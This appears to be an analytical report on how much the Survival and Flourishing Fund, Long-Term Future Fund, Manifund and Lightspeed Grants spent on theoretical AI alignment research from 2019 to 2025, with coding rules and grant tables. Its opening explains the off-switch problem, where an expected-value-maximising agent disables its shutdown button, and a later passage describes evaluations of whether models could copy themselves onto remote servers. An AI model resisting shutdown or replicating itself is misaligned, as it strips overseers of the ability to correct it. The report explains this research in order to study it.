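# How much small funders spent on theoretical alignment research, 2019 to 2025

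## The question, the funders and what counts as spending

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Many researchers study it by training models, probing them and measuring what they do. Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics and conceptual argument instead, trying to define the basic concepts precisely and to work out in advance which designs would stay safe. One part of it, agent foundations, seeks formal accounts of agents, goals, beliefs and decisions.

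A few small funders paid for much of the theoretical alignment research done from 2019 to 2025: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, which ran a single round in 2023. All four published lists of what they gave. Working out how much of that money went to theory is harder than the lists suggest, partly because "theory" has no agreed definition and partly because the listed amounts don't all measure the same thing.

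### What a theorist produces

The off switch is one problem in theoretical alignment research. Suppose an agent expects value *c* if it keeps running and a smaller value *s* if its operators shut it down, and it puts probability *p* on their pressing the button. Disabling the button gains it *p*(*c* − *s*), so an agent that maximises expected value will disable the button whenever the value it loses by doing so is less than that gain. One obvious repair is to credit the agent with a bonus of exactly *c* − *s* on shutdown. The agent then has no reason to block the button, but it has no reason to keep the button working either, and if the bonus is slightly too large, it has a reason to press the button itself. A theorist working on this problem produces definitions, proofs that proposed repairs fail and, sometimes, a better repair.

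Other theoretical work contains hardly any mathematics. For example, suppose two goals lead to the same action in every situation that comes up during training. A system with either goal earns the same reward, so developers cannot tell from the reward which goal the system has learned. The difference appears only in some situation that training left out. This kind of work produces an essay that names the failure, states the conditions under which it would occur and gives other researchers a specific claim to criticize.

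An experimenter would instead test that second argument by building a training set that fits two goals equally well, training some models on it, and counting how often they pursue each goal in new situations. This work produces code and data, and its budget includes computing time, while a theorist's budget is mostly salary. Grant lists often include both kinds of work, with little except the title to distinguish them. In the Lightspeed awards, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published alongside its own, "Jha Agent Foundations Research" ($100,400) is plainly theory and "Nabeshima Interpretability Study" ($88,900) is probably not, since interpretability usually means examining the insides of trained models. "Shard Theory Model Internals" ($116,500) could be either, or both.

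### The funders

**The Survival and Flourishing Fund** has run since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications, has them evaluated, and advises donors where to give. It began with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had financed. Other donors have joined individual rounds, including the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute, and Dustin Moskovitz became a second main funder in 2026. Its awards are large for this field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 88 grants in the 2025 round, which works out at about $390,000 each.

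Applications are evaluated by recommenders, a group that changes from round to round. They use the "S-Process" (S for simulation) rather than a vote. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), each recommender gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve for how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For a lone mathematician, the curve might start high, because the first $80,000 buys a year of work, and reach zero at $200,000. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and allots money from each one to the applicants that recommender's curves rank highest. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Tallinn sets curves for how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

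This design favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund over applicants whom everybody mildly likes, so unfashionable research can win a large award even if most evaluators rate it low. In 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit most closely associated with agent foundations, received a recommendation of $1,607,000. The six main-track recommenders accounted for $46,000 of it and the three on a separate "Freedom Track" for $1,561,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

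Some Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants fall outside the main rounds. People called speculators can approve a fast speculation grant before a round finishes, and the fund usually deducts it from the later award. In 2024 an Initiative Committee began making grants that nobody had applied for. These two kinds of grant explain most of the differences between the annual totals charted on SFF's website and the round-by-round figures in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The right-hand column below adds up the round-by-round figures.

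| Year | Published annual total | Sum of the announced rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | about $5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | about $20M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | about $16M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | about $33M | $42.3M, or $32.7M without Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | about $41M | $24.0M, or $40.6M with the Initiative Committee |
| 2025 | about $35M | $34.9M |

The published totals come to about $152 million over the seven years. The 2023 figure matches only if it excludes Lightspeed's awards, so adding Lightspeed to the chart does not count it twice, but adding it to the announced rounds does. The $2 million gap in 2022 has no obvious cause. The totals cover everything the fund supports, including DNA-synthesis screening, AI policy groups, journalism and longevity research, and theory is a small part of them.

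**The Long-Term Future Fund** made much smaller grants. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026. A committee of fund managers read applications, mostly from individuals and new projects, and made grants from pooled donations. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The average grant was about $37,000, roughly the cost of a few months of one person's time, and it barely changed in the following year.

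Some funders in this field received money from others. Part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists three recommendations to it between 2021 and 2023, worth about $2.8 million in total. Open Philanthropy also supported the Long-Term Future Fund's parent organisation, EA Funds.

**Manifund**, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. It is distinctive for its regrantors, who each receive a budget and decide alone which grants to make from it. Donors can give to a regrantor's budget or directly to a project, and a grant can go through in days. Manifund puts its 2025 total at about $6 million across 144 grants, an average of about $42,000. Some of that money did not come from regrantors, including $1.75 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which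 pools money from several donors.

**Lightspeed Grants** ran once, in the summer of 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, wanted a faster version of the S-Process with a shorter application, and it recruited its own evaluators. Tallinn was again the largest funder. The round opened with a budget of $5 million and ended with $9.62 million in recommended grants to 95 recipients. Awards ranged from $1,000 to $493,000. The median was about $55,000, and a few large awards raised the average to about $101,000.

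**Open Philanthropy**, now called Coefficient Giving, is the comparison case. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and it made grants throughout the period. Salaried staff choose the grants, and they usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications. By Manifund's count, its main AI fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025, an average of $1.7 million each. That total is more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund organised for all causes in seven years.

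### Four things that get called spending

The dollar amount in a grant announcement may be any of four things, not all of which are money spent. A *recommendation* is the amount a donor is advised to give through a grant process. A *conditional pledge* is money the donor will give only if something else happens first. A *payment* is the money the recipient receives. *Research expenditure* is what the recipient then spends on the work in question.

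The amount recommended for a group can be much larger than the amount it spends on theory. Suppose a theorist and a programmer apply together to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and receive a recommendation of $100,000. Of this, $60,000 is an ordinary grant and $40,000 is a one-to-one matching pledge, so the group must raise a dollar elsewhere for each dollar of the pledge it claims. It raises $25,000 by the deadline, so Tallinn pays $85,000 and the remaining $15,000 of the pledge lapses. Because the group has no charitable status, the money goes through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers grants for others, which keeps $5,000 as its fee. The group spends $50,000 of the remaining $80,000 on the theorist's salary and $30,000 on the programmer's experiments.

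The fund recommended $100,000, pledged $40,000 of that on conditions and paid $85,000, and $50,000 of its money bought theoretical research. Each figure is correct. Doubling the theory share by mistake would give $100,000, the same as the amount recommended. If $20,000 of the ordinary grant had come early as a speculation grant, a reader might count it twice and get $120,000. The $25,000 from outside donors may well appear in another funder's records, where it is a real payment for the same two people.

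The gaps in the actual records are similarly large. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 round, it had recommended $34.33 million, of which $9.71 million (28 per cent) was matching pledges. Only $6.15 million of the recommended money had already been paid out, all of it as speculation grants. The fund warned in the announcement that some recommendations might never become grants, for instance if the paperwork proved too difficult.

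Recipients of matching pledges chose their own matching rate, and a low rate improved an applicant's standing in the evaluation because it was expected to bring in more outside money. FAR AI, a research non-profit, chose a rate of 0.25, so Tallinn would give 25 cents for every dollar it raised elsewhere. To collect its full pledge of $719,000, it had to raise nearly $2.9 million.

Unconditional recommendations can fall through as well. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation to the theorist John Wentworth a few days after publishing it, when an earlier speculation grant had already been paid. A copy of the fund's list would show the larger, recommended amount if made in the first days of that month and nothing if made later, and neither would match what was paid.

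The Long-Term Future Fund has reported both the amount it recommended in grants and the amount it paid. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives $6,290,550 recommended and $5,363,105 paid, a shortfall of almost 15 per cent. In the sixteen months before that, the shortfall was between 6 and 7 per cent. Because the two rates differ so much, it would be hard to choose a fixed discount for converting recommendations into payments.

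Grant records are least informative about how much of a payment was spent on research. Almost every award on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists is for "general support", which the recipient may spend on any of its activities. This hardly matters for a mathematician working alone, because general support for one theorist mostly covers that person's living costs. But an institute that funds theory, policy and public communication from one budget could spend a million-dollar grant entirely on theory or almost entirely on other work, and the entry on the list would be the same.

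### The choices behind any total

The total depends on which work counts as theoretical alignment research. The narrowest count includes only grants whose main output is definitions, theorems or conceptual arguments, so it leaves out theorists at organisations that also do other work. A wider count adds programmes that build on a mathematical theory but also run experiments. The widest also adds groups for which theory is one activity among several, and so includes a good deal of money that did not fund theory.

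The next decision is which funders to include, which depends on whether to count money at the original donor or at the last grantmaker. Either choice is defensible, but adding the two totals is not, because it could count the same money twice. For example, a dollar from Tallinn could pass through the Long-Term Future Fund on its way to a researcher and appear on both funders' lists.

The funders' published records limit what can be counted as spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed published mainly recommendations. The Long-Term Future Fund reported both recommendations and payments, and Manifund's site records transfers as donors make them. A total across all four will therefore mix recommendations with payments unless somebody converts one into the other, and for matching pledges the conversion depends on how much each recipient raised. None of the funders' grant lists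 shows how much recipients went on to spend on theory, which is what most people asking the question want to know.

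## Deciding which grants paid for theory

Somebody has to decide which grants paid for theory before adding them up, and searching a grant list for the word "theory" doesn't work. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, that search would pick up $634,000 for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains researchers in every branch of alignment. It would miss the $55,000 that the fund recommended in 2023 for Orthogonal, a small group that worked almost entirely on formal theories of alignment.

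### The four codes

Each grant counted in later sections has one of four codes. A coder chooses the code by applying the tests below to what the recipient was doing in the year of the grant.

| Code | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Core theory | Work whose main output is definitions, theorems or conceptual arguments about agency or alignment | Without any experiments, most of the output would still exist |
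| Theory-led work | A programme that starts from a mathematical or conceptual theory and also runs experiments, tools or training | Without the theory, the rest of the programme would lose its point |
| Adjacent work | A group in which alignment theory is one activity among several | Without the theory, most of the group's work would carry on |
| Excluded | Everything else, including infrastructure, forums and general training | The grant supports no alignment theory, or it supports the field as a whole |

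The narrow count is core theory alone. The middle count adds theory-led work, and the broad count adds adjacent work as well.

Suppose a group of four includes a mathematician who proves theorems about when an agent can trust a modified copy of itself. If her three colleagues test the theorems on language models, the group is theory-led, because the tests have no purpose without the theorems. If they write policy briefs instead, the group is adjacent, because they would write the briefs even without the theorems. If the colleagues are mathematicians working on the same problem, the group is core.

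Three conventions settle most of the remaining unclear cases. Each grant gets one code for its whole amount. A grant's stated purpose takes priority over the recipient's reputation. When two codes are about equally plausible on the evidence, the grant gets the one further from core, so that the narrow count includes only money that fairly clearly paid for theory.

The exclusions remove some money that theorists depend on. Many of them publish on LessWrong, and the fund recommended $1,311,000 in 2025 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs it. But experimenters and policy researchers use the site too, and there is no sensible way to work out what fraction of it is theory. Offices, AI Safety Camp and MATS are excluded for the same reason, including the $316,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS in June 2022 (Bergal, 2023). An event devoted to one theory does count as theory-led, so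 I include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $20,000 for the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

### Recipient, purpose or share

A coder could decide by recipient, by stated purpose, or by the share of the recipient's staff or output that is theoretical.

Coding grants by recipient is quick, and two people will usually get the same answer. It fails when an organisation changes what it does, or when the coder misidentifies the recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has one column for the organisation it chose and another for the charity that receives the money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is listed in the second column for AI Impacts, a project that mostly studies the likely course of AI development. Coding by that column would credit MIRI with another $1.32 million between 2019 and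 2023, none of it for agent foundations.

A grant's stated purpose would be the best guide to whether it paid for theory, but funders don't always state one. The Long-Term Future Fund usually does, as in "$72,000 in July 2022 for a research and networking retreat". The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually writes "General support", which doesn't show what kind of work the grant paid for. Sometimes it adds a project name, as in "General support of Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs", and the name then indicates the purpose. A few of its grants do state a purpose, mostly those from the Initiative Committee. The one that matters here is a $300,000 grant to the Topos Institute in 2024 for "CatColab development", which is work on a piece of software.

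Coding by share comes closest to what people want to know, because it tries to estimate how much of the money paid for theory. But few recipients publish the figures this requires, and where they do, different measures of the same organisation can differ by a factor of three.

| Grant | By recipient | By stated purpose | By share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility proofs, 2022, $170,000 | Core | Core | Core |
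| Alignment Research Center, 2022, $2,179,000 | Core | None stated | 18 to 54 per cent theory |
| Alignment Research Center (Evals Team), 2023, $3,247,000 | Core | Excluded | Excluded |
| MIRI, 2025, $1,607,000 pledge | Core | None stated | Mostly policy and communication |
| Timaeus, 2024, $343,000 | Theory-led | None stated | Mostly experiments |
| Topos Institute, 2024, $300,000 | Adjacent | Excluded | Unknown |

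The methods classify small projects with descriptive names the same way, but their results differ for the large organisations, which received most of the money.

### The Alignment Research Center in 2022

The largest award among the hard cases went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, in the year it began doing non-theoretical work as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC as "General Support".

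The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began 2022 with two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. In *ARC is hiring!*, it said it wanted people who could design algorithms, prove theorems or formalise concepts. Christiano and Xu were working on "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to train a system to report honestly what it believes. A grant for this work would have been easy to code as theory.

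During the year Elizabeth Barnes built up a separate team at ARC, called ARC Evals, to test whether advanced AI systems had dangerous capabilities. *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev* describes the team as "mostly siloed from ARC's other projects". Its work was experimental. The team would give a model a task such as installing a language model on a remote server, let it run commands, and watch where it got stuck, to see how close models were to copying themselves without human help.

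ARC's tax filing for 2022, which Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces, lists both theoretical work and evaluations. The theorists released a paper on "heuristic estimators", procedures that would estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimator might predict how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, even when the event is too rare to turn up in testing. The evaluations project hired six people. The filing reports total expenses of $1,425,170 for the year and does not divide them between theory and evaluations.

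There are at least three ways to estimate the split:

- Xu's pay was equal to 54 per cent of ARC's wage bill for 2022, and Christiano took no salary. At that rate, about $1.19 million of the award was for theory.
- Two theorists and six evaluators make theory 25 per cent of the headcount, or $545,000.
- The award was larger than everything ARC spent in 2022, so at least a third of it must have lasted into 2023. Siviq's copy of the 2023 filing shows $938,180 for theoretical research out of $5.1 million in programme spending, or 18 per cent. That would make the theory share about $401,000.

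The last estimate seems the most relevant, because it covers a year in which ARC was probably spending the money. But it assumes that the award paid for theory and evaluations in proportion to their budgets, which the fund may not have intended. In the first half of 2023, the fund separately recommended $3,247,000 for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)". Perhaps the 2022 application came mainly from the theorists, or perhaps the evaluations team was still too new to apply alone. The fund allows its recommenders to publish their own inputs, so notes from any one of the six who took part could settle the question.

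On the evidence from 2022, ARC had two largely separate activities, so its award counts as adjacent. This coding decision affects the totals more than any other. A coder who thought the fund had meant to support Christiano's research would add $2,179,000 to the narrow count, so any total is worth knowing both with and without this award.

The fund's later grant to ARC, $197,000 in 2024, is easier to classify and counts as core theory. The evaluations team had left to become a separate organisation, METR, so the money went to what remained. In 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* described a permanent theory team of three, whose work was often close to pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. ARC ran a few small experiments, but it described its research as an attempt to combine the study of networks' internals with formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves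 as specified.

Open Philanthropy also gave ARC $1,250,000 over two years for "general support", so the problem is not limited to small funders. ARC's 2022 work has to have the same code for both funders, or a comparison between them will be meaningless.

### MIRI before and after 2023

Most people in the field associate MIRI with theory, but theory was its main focus only until 2017. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), the institute focused on agent foundations from 2013. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort went into new, "engineering-heavy" research directions, which its leaders judged in December 2020 to have largely failed. In 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans while supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

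Research continued after that, but as a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives "broad public communication and policy change" as the top priority and mentions continued support for various technical programmes. Answering a question from Roko (2024), a member of the communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The new research team worked on technical governance, such as how countries might enforce an agreement on AI, which MIRI (2024) also ranks above technical alignment.

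The timing of the fund's support for MIRI makes it hard to classify by recipient alone. The fund recommended $883,000 in 2020, nothing from 2021 to 2023, $54,000 in 2024 and a matching pledge of $1,607,000 in 2025, so about 65 per cent of the total came after the turn to policy. Coding by recipient would label all $2.5 million as core theory and make 2025 the fund's largest year of support for agent foundations at MIRI.

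Grants to MIRI from 2023 onward count as adjacent. The best evidence for this is that donors who wanted to pay for mathematics at MIRI could do so by name. The fund separately lists grants to the Eisenstat Research Program, a theoretical project that MIRI partly hosts, of $103,000 in 2024 and $593,000 in 2025.

The 2020 money is harder to classify. MIRI was at the end of its engineering phase and agent foundations was no longer its main work, but the engineering grew out of its conceptual picture of what makes alignment difficult. "Theory-led" is the closest category for grants from 2019 to 2022. Someone who gave more weight to MIRI's reputation would class them as "core", which would add $883,000 to the narrow count from this fund alone.

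### Mathematics plus something else

Timaeus began applying singular learning theory to alignment in October 2023. The theory concerns the loss landscape, an imaginary surface that gives a network's error at every possible setting of its parameters. According to the theory, the shape of the surface near a solution determines how complex that solution is, and training involves a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The local learning coefficient measures this complexity.

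The mathematics existed before Timaeus did, but *Timaeus's First Four Months* explains that nobody knew whether its central quantities could be estimated in large networks, or whether its predictions held for realistic models. Most of the group's work in 2024 addressed those two questions. *Timaeus in 2024* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a family of regression problems. Some networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with one that memorised the problems in the training set. The theory's explanation is that the memorised solution is more accurate but more complex, so networks switch to it only once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. Other work found stages of development that did not show up in the training error, and improved the estimation method until it ran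 on models with billions of parameters.

Timaeus is the clearest case of theory-led work on any of the lists. Its experiments exist to test the theory or to measure something the theory defines, so hardly any of them would make sense without it. *Announcing Timaeus* calls this a "full stack" approach, running from pure mathematics to machine learning. Judged by output alone, Timaeus is a machine learning laboratory, with 1,943 trained models posted on the site Hugging Face, while agent foundations researchers need almost none.

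Simplex gets the same code for the same reason. It starts from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, and looks inside trained networks for the structures the theory predicts. The fund recommended $74,000 for it in 2024.

The Topos Institute, by contrast, does plenty of mathematics, but much of it is not about alignment. Its field is applied category theory, which describes how systems combine into larger systems. The institute produces definitions and theorems, so its work meets the core code's requirement on method. But the code also requires the work to be about agency or alignment, and most category theory is no more about AI than about chemistry or databases. The fund's recommendations to Topos from 2020 to 2025 total $2.7 million. They count as adjacent, except for the $300,000 for CatColab, which the convention on stated purposes excludes. There is a fairly strong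 case for excluding the rest too, depending on whether the fund saw Topos as a source of tools for alignment or simply as good mathematics.

Three other groups are adjacent because they combine theory with other work. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, partly through fellowships, and only some of its fellows work on theory. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studies how agents behave when many of them interact, using both conceptual work and experiments on language models. Its name varies slightly from year to year on the fund's list, so a search for one exact name will miss some of its $1.25 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which received $2.7 million across three rounds, works on conflict between advanced AI systems and the suffering it could cause. Its game theory work on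 when agents can make credible commitments would be core on its own, but the centre also runs experiments and supports people who want to enter the field.

The adjacent code for these three groups reflects a lack of information more than a finding about them, because the only description available is "General support".

### Impossibility proofs and beginners

In 2022 the fund recommended $170,000 for a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, and in 2024 it recommended $135,000 for one called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. Both grants are core, because impossibility proofs are ordinary results in mathematics and much of the accepted work in agent foundations consists of proofs that some proposed design fails. The second classification is less certain, since only the project's title identifies it as a conceptual argument. Some people would leave both grants out of a figure for alignment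 research, because an argument that nobody can align advanced AI does not help anybody align it. A further $274,000 in 2023 went to the research group of Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued that advanced AI cannot be controlled. That grant is adjacent, because the recipient was a university cybersecurity laboratory with other interests.

Some of these arguments may be wrong, but coders do not judge whether they are, because they would then have to referee every paper. Mainstream theory would raise the same difficulty. In a comment under *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, one reader doubted that the open problems in ARC's paper on heuristic estimators were useful or interesting. ARC conceded in reply that its explanation of how the estimators would help was neither clear nor complete. If coders had to judge usefulness, a sceptical coder and an enthusiastic one would produce very different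 totals from the same list.

The classification of a grant to someone who hopes to become a theorist depends on what that person plans to do with the money. Suppose that the Long-Term Future Fund gives $30,000 for six months to each of three physicists who want to change careers. The first plans to write a paper on how to define goals for an agent that is part of its environment. Her grant is core, whether or not she finishes, because it pays for theoretical work. The second plans to study logic and decision theory to prepare for such work, so his grant is adjacent. The third plans to "transition into AI safety", which could lead to a job in policy or engineering, so her grant is excluded.

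The same reasoning applies to the $72,000 retreat in July 2022. It was for winners of a contest that asked for proposed solutions to a theoretical problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Spending a week with other entrants is a kind of training, but I count the retreat as theory-led because the training was in one theory.

### A cause-by-cause study of the 2025 round

One published analysis has sorted part of this money by cause rather than by method. It covered all 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Its author looked briefly at each organisation's website and assigned it one or two causes, such as AI or biosecurity.

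Some organisations do more than one kind of work, so the author calculated a minimum and a maximum for each cause. The minimum counted only organisations that clearly did mainly that kind of work. The maximum added the full award of every organisation that listed the cause as one of two. The author took the average as the best guess. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million and the maximum $30.6 million, giving a best guess of $29.4 million, or 86 per cent of the round.

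The author considered only what each organisation had done in the previous two years, because many older grantees had moved into AI. Grants to MIRI and ARC call for the same precaution. The author also reported a range, which shows how much the result depends on the mixed cases. The narrow and broad counts give a similar range, since the narrow count assumes that none of the money for mixed groups paid for theory and the broad count assumes that all of it did.

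The categories are much too coarse to identify theory grants. "AI" covers journalism, lobbying, chip security, evaluations and agent foundations, so the 86 per cent could contain almost any amount of theory. The analysis also includes mathematical research among the causes outside AI, so a mathematical institute with an interest in alignment might not appear under AI.

Averaging the minimum and maximum also works less well for theory than for AI. For AI, the two were about $2.5 million apart, which is small next to a best guess of $29.4 million, so the midpoint could not be far wrong. In the same round, the fund recommended $3.7 million for just five of the adjacent groups: MIRI, PIBBSS, the Alignment of Complex Systems group, Topos and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Using the midpoint would assume that half of that money paid for alignment theory. The true share at MIRI in 2025 was surely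 lower, and there is no reason to expect the errors at the other four groups to offset that.

### Testing the rule with a second coder

A rule like this is useful only if other people can apply it and get roughly the same answers. The standard test is to have two coders independently apply the written rule to the same list, then compare their results.

Simple agreement would flatter the rule, because most grants on these lists obviously have nothing to do with theory. Imagine 200 grants. Each coder marks 20 as theory and 180 as excluded, but they choose the same grants as theory in only 10 cases. They still agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the coders did than chance:

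κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of each code at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the 90 per cent agreement came from grants that were easy to exclude.

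Kappa gives every grant equal weight, but a disagreement over ARC's 2022 award changes the dollar total as much as a dozen disagreements over grants the size of the one for impossibility proofs. Each coder should therefore also report their narrow, middle and broad dollar totals. If the kappa is poor but the totals are close, the disagreements concern small grants and hardly matter.

Publishing the codes, one row per grant with the evidence for each, would help most. A reader who thinks that Topos belongs outside the count could then change its rows and see the new total. The list would also show where the coders disagreed. If they split on every Topos grant, the definition needs work, whereas scattered differences suggest haste or missing information. Coders who agree could still be wrong, since two people from the same research community might share a mistaken idea of what MIRI was doing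 in 2020. The codes behind the totals in the following sections come from a single reading of the records, and no second coder has checked them.

### Strict or generous

The best argument for a strict definition is that people usually want to know whether someone who wants to do alignment theory can find a funder. Money that goes to a large organisation with a theorist on staff does little for that person. A generous count can even mislead. Including MIRI's 2025 pledge would make that year look excellent for theory, when the fund had mainly backed a campaign to stop AI development. The strict count is also less sensitive to mistakes, because most purely theoretical grants are small and misclassifying one changes the total little.

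A strict definition, however, leaves out theory that certainly happened. ARC reported spending $938,180 on theoretical research in 2023, yet the narrow count includes none of the fund's award from the previous year. The definition can also exclude theorists because they test their claims. A mathematician who works alone counts as core, but if she hires two people to check whether her predictions hold in real networks, the narrow count excludes the whole group, including her own salary. That seems perverse, since by most standards her theory has improved. A generous definition avoids both problems and reflects the fact that theorists are often paid by organisations that raise money for something else.

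The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. The narrow count is the right one for deciding whether lone theorists are short of money. As an estimate of total spending on theory, it is too low and the broad count is too high, probably by a lot. The middle count is the best estimate of the three. It wrongly includes the experimenters at groups like Timaeus and wrongly leaves out the theorists at groups like ARC, but these errors at least partly offset each other and may be similar in size. The fund recommended $1.07 million for Timaeus from 2023 to 2025, presumably mostly for experimental work, and the theory share of ARC's 2022 award was between $0.4 million and $1.2 million.

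## Recommendation lists: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of every award it has recommended, and those from 2019 to 2025 total $150.95 million. Core theory accounts for $3.2 million of that, or about 2 per cent. Including theory-led programmes brings the figure to $5.4 million, and including groups that do some theory among other things brings it to $19.7 million, or 13 per cent. Lightspeed Grants recommended far less money in its one round, but a much larger share of it was for theory.

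### The list by year

The table names every award in the three counts. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the last column covers all causes.

| Year | Core theory | Theory-led work | Adjacent work | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 2020 | 0 | **883**: MIRI | **1,074**: Center for Human-Compatible AI 779, Topos 295 | 5,425 |
| 2021 | **898**: Andrew Critch | 0 | **2,166**: Center on Long-Term Risk 1,218, Center for Human-Compatible AI 498, Topos 450 | 19,365 |
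| 2022 | **170**: Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs | 0 | **4,222**: Alignment Research Center 2,179, Topos 1,050, Alignment of Complex Systems 425, ALTER 400, Center for Human-Compatible AI 168 | 18,222 |
| 2023 | **55**: Orthogonal | **475**: Timaeus 455, singular learning theory summit 20 | **2,572**: Center on Long-Term Risk 1,327, Center for Human-Compatible AI 631, Yampolskiy 274, PIBBSS 186, Topos 73, Alignment of Complex Systems 58, ALTER 23 | 31,237 |
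| 2024 | **435**: Alignment Research Center 197, AGI Inherent Non-Safety 135, Eisenstat 103 | **417**: Timaeus 343, Simplex 74 | **431**: Topos 313, Alignment of Complex Systems 64, MIRI 54 | 40,567 |
| 2025 | **1,667**: Eisenstat 593, John Wentworth 258, AFFINE 244 (two awards), David Lorell 230, James Payor 202, CORAL 140 | **404**: Timaeus 276, Live Theory 128 | **3,829**: MIRI 1,607, PIBBSS 1,014, Alignment of Complex Systems 706, Topos 220, Center on Long-Term Risk 200, ALTER 82 | 34,335 |
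| Total | **3,225** | **2,179** | **14,294** | **150,951** |

The largest core award went to Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Critch's interests include logical uncertainty, "boundary theory" and open source game theory, which studies how programs behave when they can read one another's code. Most such work needs no experiments. Critch also helped set up the fund and design the S-Process, so some readers may prefer to exclude this award, which would bring the narrow count to $2.33 million.

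The Center for Human-Compatible AI counts as adjacent because it combines mathematical models of how machines could learn what people want with a good deal of ordinary machine learning. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, has supported mathematical alignment research alongside biosecurity and policy work. Live Theory counts as theory-led because it combines conceptual work with prototype software.

A few coding decisions move the totals by more than all the small grants combined:

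| Coding decision | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | $3.23M | $5.40M | $19.70M |
| Alignment Research Center's 2022 award is core | $5.40M | $7.58M | $19.70M |
| MIRI's 2020 awards are core | $4.11M | $5.40M | $19.70M |
| Critch's award is adjacent | $2.33M | $4.51M | $19.70M |
| Topos is outside the count | $3.23M | $5.40M | $17.30M |
| Mila and David Krueger's group are adjacent | $3.23M | $5.40M | $24.70M |

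The Alignment Research Center's 2022 award was $2,179,000, which happens to equal the total for the theory-led tier. Coding the award as core would raise the narrow count by two-thirds. Leaving out all of the center's money, including its 2024 core grant, would lower the narrow count to $3.03 million.

The last row of the table contains two awards that the broad count leaves out. Mila, a machine learning institute in Quebec, received $4 million in 2024 for "Safe AI for Humanity", and David Krueger's group at Cambridge received $1 million in 2021. Both have produced some alignment theory but mainly do machine learning, and nothing on the list ties either award to theory. A more generous count could reasonably include them. There is less of a case for including the $480,000 that the fund lists for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, since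 "normative theory" here means moral and political philosophy.

### From institutions to named theorists

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended no grants for alignment theory in 2019. Its largest recipients that year were 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice ($320,000), the discussion site LessWrong ($260,000) and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning ($260,000).

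From 2020 to 2022, money for theory came in a few large awards to institutions or to people inside them. MIRI's $883,000 is listed as four grants only because three donors contributed over two rounds. The one small core award in those years was the $170,000 for impossibility proofs. Almost nobody on the list resembled a theorist with no institution, working on agent foundations with one or two colleagues.

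In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended seven core awards to six projects. They totaled $1,667,000, just over half of the core money in all seven years. The awards ranged from $79,000 to $593,000, with a median of $202,000, which is roughly the cost of employing one or two researchers for a year.

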